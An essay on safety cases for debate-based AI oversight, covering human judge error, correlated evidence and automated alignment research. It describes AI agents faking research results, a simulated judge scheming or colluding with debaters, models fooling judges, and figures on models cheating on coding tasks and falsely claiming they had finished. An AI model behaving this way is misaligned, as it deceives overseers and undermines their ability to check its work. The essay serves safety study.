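A developer whose judge leans towards hopeful answers can still argue that a system is safe, but has to say how often the judge errs and why that is tolerable. Developers usually make this argument in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, with evidence for each claim. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a system trained by debate. One of its claims is about people, and developers could defend it in several ways, but none of them is secure.

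### What the case assumes about people

The system is an agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection, on questions that would take a person roughly one to three weeks. After about 12 hours it sends back something like a research paper, and the developer resets the datacentre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The safety case makes four claims:

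1. Training has taught the debaters to play about as well as they can.
2. When they play that well, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because debate and retraining continue.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

People come into the second claim, which depends on the ideal process M giving true answers. M needs so many judgements that a language model has to stand in for the judge. Buhl and colleagues therefore need a limit on people's systematic error about reality, and a separate limit on the simulated judge's systematic error about what people would say. If people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_H$ of questions, and the simulation departs from them on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_S$, then

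$$\Pr(\text{simulated judge is wrong}) \le \varepsilon_H + \varepsilon_S$$

The simulated judge can be wrong only where the person is wrong or where the two differ. If the person is wrong on at most 2% of questions and the simulation differs from the person on at most 1%, the simulated judge is wrong on at most 3%. Both limits have to hold on the questions that trained debaters bring up.

The evidence about people would come from trial debates. In mathematics, developers can compare the verdicts with the right answers. In other subjects, they can check that verdicts look reasonable and don't show known biases. Buhl and colleagues point out that results from mathematics may not carry over to other subjects and that people may have biases nobody has noticed. It is also unclear how much systematic error is acceptable.

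Buhl and colleagues worry most that the simulated judge will scheme, deliberately misrepresenting what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Developers could offer tests showing that the model isn't capable of that much planning and deception. But the judge also has to be capable enough to follow the debate, and Buhl and colleagues leave open whether this argument would work for such a model. They hope that whatever prevents scheming in the debaters will also prevent it in the judge.

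A simulated judge can also fail without scheming. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debates that made people more accurate seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate. Kenton and colleagues' model learned to fool an AI judge with fake comments that a person might well have ignored. Nobody had trained either judge to imitate particular people, and a judge trained that way might do better. Developers can test such a judge without an answer key by giving people the same debates and comparing verdicts, but they would have to repeat the test as the debaters improve.

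### How many errors the setting can absorb

Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much damage as the agent could cause, and argue that a single run can't contain enough errors to do serious harm. The argument works only in a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little harm. If d is the most harm that one decision can do, and k is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, the setting is low-stakes when dk is small compared with everything at stake.

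Let Z be the number of bad actions the agent needs to get a false paper past every check. Take an agent that makes 1,000 decisions per run and is wrong 1% of the time, so that a run contains 10 bad decisions on average, and let Z be 30. If the errors are independent, fewer than one run in a million contains 30 of them. But an average of 10 bad decisions, on its own, guarantees only that

$$\Pr(\text{a run contains at least } Z \text{ bad decisions}) \le \frac{1000 \times 0.01}{30} = \frac{1}{3}$$

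The true figure depends on how much the errors cluster, and a judge's blind spots make them cluster. Suppose Hugh can't recognise a faulty statistical method. Most runs may be fine, but a run that relies on the method contains dozens of bad decisions he would approve.

Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from spreading sabotage over several runs. Buhl and colleagues note that copies of one model might still coordinate without communicating, because they are alike. An agent could also mislead people slowly, through papers that contain nothing strictly false.

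Keeping the stakes low also depends on people, who have to enforce the isolation and the resets. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises a similar reliance on people in a Google DeepMind argument that its models are unable to scheme. That argument assumed that oversight of AI systems inside the company would work at least as well as oversight of employees. The review includes a counter-argument that the company had asserted this without demonstrating it. Its examples of severe harm despite ordinary oversight are the CrowdStrike outage and incidents at Knight Capital and Société Générale. It also includes a prediction that the capacity to review work won't grow as fast as the amount of work AI systems produce. Three famous failures are little evidence of how often oversight fails, but the company still needs evidence that it usually succeeds.

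Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous systems probably won't be in low-stakes settings. They hope that early, well-contained systems could do research that makes later ones safe. They also suggest using debate to screen many candidate actions before the system takes one. They think people may make fewer mistakes about the most harmful actions, which seems plausible for accidents, but less so for a system that searches for harmful actions people won't recognise. Overall, they judge that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

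### Five ways to defend the claim about people

| Argument | Premise that carries the weight | Best objection |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the human | Training, tools and expertise remove the errors that matter | They remove the errors developers know about, and debaters look for the others |
| Assume less of the human | People are reliable on the few simple judgements that remain | Nobody has measured this when an opponent writes what they read |
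| Limit the questions or the stakes | The errors that get through can't add up to a disaster | Errors with a common cause arrive together, and the most dangerous uses are high-stakes |
| Test on known answers and extrapolate | People err about as often where nobody knows the answer | Nobody can check this on the questions that matter |
| Appeal to reflection | People would reach a definite, true answer with enough time and help, and the system's answers match it | More thought may not correct a mistake that only an experiment would expose |

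UK AISI's research agenda lists many ways to improve human input, such as giving confident raters more weight, pooling several raters, letting them discuss their preferences, letting them question the strong model, or giving them weaker AI assistants. It describes the problem as designing rules that lead flawed individuals to good collective decisions, and compares this to representative democracy. However, Elasky and colleagues cite a study of four oversight games in which every method worked less often as the overseen system grew stronger, although debate held up best. This suggests that a better-trained judge would keep up with the system for longer, but not indefinitely.

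*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) favours assuming less about the judge. It concludes that as AI systems outgrow human understanding, oversight will depend less on the judge's scrutiny and more on rules that enforce truth-seeking. Such rules can reduce what the human has to do, but the safety case still needs evidence about how well people do the rest. The guarantee from Zhang and colleagues, for example, depends on how reliably people carry out each check. It is easier to measure how often people misread a conference schedule than how often they misjudge a research programme, so this argument is most convincing when the work splits into small steps with definite answers.

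An appeal to reflection assumes that people would find the answer by thinking longer with help. This is a stronger assumption than UK AISI's, which is that an output's quality is knowable in theory, even if nobody can discern it yet. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, give a discouraging example from physics. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They gave up this idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. A developer who appeals to what Hugh would say on reflection therefore has to specify which experiments Hugh could run, and some experiments on powerful AI systems would be too dangerous.

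### From mathematics to questions with no agreed test

A safety case that tests judges on mathematics and then trusts them on open research questions relies on an argument like this:

1. In debates about mathematics, judges are systematically wrong at most 1% of the time.
2. On open research questions, they are wrong for the same reasons and about as often.
3. So on those questions, they are also systematically wrong at most about 1% of the time.

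Running more debates about mathematics makes line 1 more certain but doesn't support line 2, and there are specific reasons to doubt line 2. In a proof, a term normally keeps one definition throughout. In an argument that a model is honest, Alice could use "honest" to mean "says nothing false" in one subclaim and "hides nothing" in another. If each judge sees only one subclaim, they can all judge correctly and still support a false conclusion. Buhl and colleagues warn of this problem and say that prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent it. Trials in mathematics would rarely reveal it. They also wouldn't reveal wishful thinking about whether a company's new model is safe, because judges rarely care whether a theorem turns out to be true or false.

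Questions with known answers may also be unusual in other ways. Jan Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports that researchers at Anthropic spent much of 2025 on oversight methods for hard tasks without clear criteria, and made little progress. Their best guess is that their labelled tasks don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that elicit better reasoning couldn't help. If so, a method's results on labelled tasks may be a poor guide to how well it works on the unlabelled tasks it was meant for.

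Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar gap in training the system itself. Developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design good new ones. If the existing tests miss some kind of dishonesty, the agent could predict their results perfectly and still design tests that miss it. To find out whether the skill had carried over, the developers would have to judge the new tests, which they couldn't do in the first place. Otherwise, they would need a theory of how training generalises that is good enough to predict the outcome.

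In many fields, people can check an extrapolation by testing it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from UK AISI's alignment team, describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. A developer could train an AI system to make money by having it trade with a pretend account, then trade with a real one, and finally run a company. Each test is more informative than the one before but also riskier, though a developer could probably survive failing even the last. For alignment, the most direct test is to deploy a superhuman system and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

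Developers can at least shorten the extrapolation. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods by sandwiching and on research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends. These problems involve fuzzy judgements, but their outcomes are now known. If judges were wrong 1% of the time in mathematics, 3% in debugging and 10% in judging which research findings held up, line 2 would be false, and developers would know to expect more errors as criteria become vaguer. They would still have to guess how much further the error rate rises for superhuman systems.

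*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some encouraging evidence. AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy, and improved the methods for each fault using scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in nearly all of a set of open-ended audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods tuned on only one benchmark didn't carry over. If human judgement is similar, developers should test judges in several very different subjects before extrapolating. But the researchers could score the models in all these settings, so the experiment doesn't test the final step of extrapolating to questions that nobody can score.

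### When AI systems write the evidence

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research, and each generation of agents helps decide whether the next is safe. The result is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. They argue that this estimate could be confidently wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

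The argument rests on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how they know. It is much harder to decide how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a far more capable one, and experts who agree about it may all be wrong.

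Human research contains such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why they may be harder to catch in research by AI agents:

- Training rewards work that people approve, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. One might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which gives the test away to the model taking it.
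- Copies of an agent share weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers may hurry, and may overlook connections between papers.
- Some arguments may use concepts that people can't follow.

Approval training can make research more accurate while making the remaining errors harder to find. For example, an agent might make 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 90. If training removes those 90, reviewers would miss all 10 that remain. Someone who estimates the agent's reliability from the errors reviewers find would then conclude that it makes no errors.

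Bowkis and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that models already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models will fake success when they can't achieve it, but not that reviewers are fooled. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

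### Adding up evidence that shares a flaw

A developer can also reach a false conclusion from sound papers by wrongly treating them as independent. If three independent checks each miss a flaw 10% of the time, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, all three miss it 10% of the time, so the second and third checks add nothing.

To see what happens in between, let ρ be the probability that all three checks depend on the same assumption and give the same result. Otherwise they are independent. The correlation between any two checks is then ρ, and

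$$\Pr(\text{all three miss the flaw}) = 0.1\,\rho + 0.001\,(1-\rho)$$

| Correlation between checks | All three miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 10% |

A correlation of just 0.1 between the checks makes them eleven times as likely to all miss the flaw. Adding more checks after that barely helps, because even ten would all miss it 1% of the time.

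Correlation between checks can have a large effect on a safety assessment. Say a developer starts with a 20% probability that the next agent is scheming, and all three checks find nothing. If the checks never raise a false alarm, the probability falls to about 1 in 4,000 when they are independent, but only to about 1 in 41 when they are fully correlated. The same problem affects Buhl and colleagues' plan to debate each finished paper several times and use only those that pass every time. If the judge has a blind spot about a paper's subject, the second debate will probably go the same way as the first.

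In Bowkis and colleagues' example, ten papers each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of why models behave as they do, much as the 30 tram papers relied on one faulty survey. Someone who reads all ten might notice this, but other connections are harder to see. Three checks could each miss a flaw 10% of the time, and any two of them could both miss it 1% of the time, as they would if they were independent. But the third might still miss the flaw whenever the other two do. All three would then miss it 1% of the time instead of 0.1%, and a developer who compared every pair of checks would find no correlation.

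Debate doesn't solve this, according to Bowkis and colleagues, because it usually breaks a claim into parts that combine by simple logic. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. An agent could reduce the evidence to a few key papers, but then people would have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a few new papers that capture what a large body of research found. The developer would score these papers by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions, and people would check only the new papers. People would have less evidence to combine, but the new papers could repeat a blind spot in the original research.

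Developers could also try to measure the correlations between safety tests, but a reader commenting on the online summary of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warned that such measurements can mislead. Before 2008, analysts who priced bundles of mortgages estimated correlations from a period when house prices had only risen, and their estimates failed when prices fell. Similarly, correlations measured on today's models may not hold for a model that has learned to recognise all the tests.

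### Whether human input can be good enough

Buhl, Pfau and Irving co-wrote papers on both sides of this question, the debate safety case in 2025 and Bowkis and colleagues' paper in 2026. In 2025 they were "tentatively optimistic" that better processes and debate rules could improve human input. In 2026 they thought that choosing, training and equipping judges better was "likely to be insufficient" without more sophisticated oversight methods. These positions are compatible, since the 2025 paper also relied on better debate rules. But the 2025 paper reduced the risk of human bias by limiting the system to technical AI research, where the 2026 paper found some of the hardest judgements.

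Leike is more optimistic, because developers only need to oversee an automated researcher about as good as people are, rather than a superintelligence. That researcher can then work out how to align more capable systems. Experts will be able to read and understand its work because it is in their own field. Leike adds that researchers can already measure progress in many areas of alignment, and that they spend very little of their time on decisions requiring research taste.

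In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith notes that much alignment research consists of experiments that look like normal science, which he thinks people have a good record of evaluating. He worries more about research that nobody can test by experiment or check formally.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner deliberately stayed on the easier side of this line. They accept that flawed human judgement can let an automated researcher's errors through, and chose tasks where benchmarks determine what works. Their agents' best methods beat the best human ideas for all seven faults on which they compared the two. But the 28 human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning AI method was the best of about 150. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also found and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. They can't count cheating that their monitoring missed, so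 hidden errors are possible even when a benchmark determines success.

In a reply to Leike, Pfau argued that fuzzy judgements are part of nearly all research, including decisions about what to plot and which patterns to report, so developers can't separate them out and check them. Pfau also argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that this would stop working if one model, or a few similar ones, did most of the research. If Pfau is right, the time researchers spend on judgements of taste is a poor measure of how much those judgements matter, since a minute spent deciding which result to believe can matter more than a week of coding.

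Another reader of the summary expected less false confidence and more wasted effort. People know that AI-written research contains errors, even if they don't know where, so this reader expected them to give it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones. This is a good reply to the fear that people will take AI research at face value, but the right discount depends on the number of papers. By the formula used earlier for juries, ten papers with an average correlation of 0.1 are worth about five independent ones, and a thousand are worth about ten. People should divide the number of papers by two in the first case and by a hundred in the second. If they keep dividing by two, they will become overconfident as papers accumulate.

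A commenter who works on testing robots and other physical AI systems thought that Bowkis and colleagues had overstated how much of the problem is hard, because engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many of them their tests cover, and keep looking for kinds they have missed. The commenter conceded that this doesn't help with adding up correlated evidence, and that the hardest cases are those where a system behaves differently because someone is testing it. Those cases are central to any assessment of scheming.

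The two sides could partly settle their disagreement by finding out how quickly human judgement gets worse as systems improve. UK AISI's alignment team asks in its note how far lessons from today's models apply to superhuman ones, and one reader replied that AI progress has been fast but continuous, with small gaps between releases. Small gaps would let judges extrapolate a little at a time, but they help less if an error in assessing one generation goes unnoticed and the next generation builds on it.

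Irving and Pfau have since co-founded Sequent, a nonprofit that later became Resolution. It aims for more confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence, through a range of theoretical and experimental projects, "all of which could fail". Its founders expect theory to be better than experiments at showing which automated research is promising. A proof could replace many fuzzy judgements about evidence, but people would still have to judge whether its assumptions hold for real models and, for a method like debate, for real judges.
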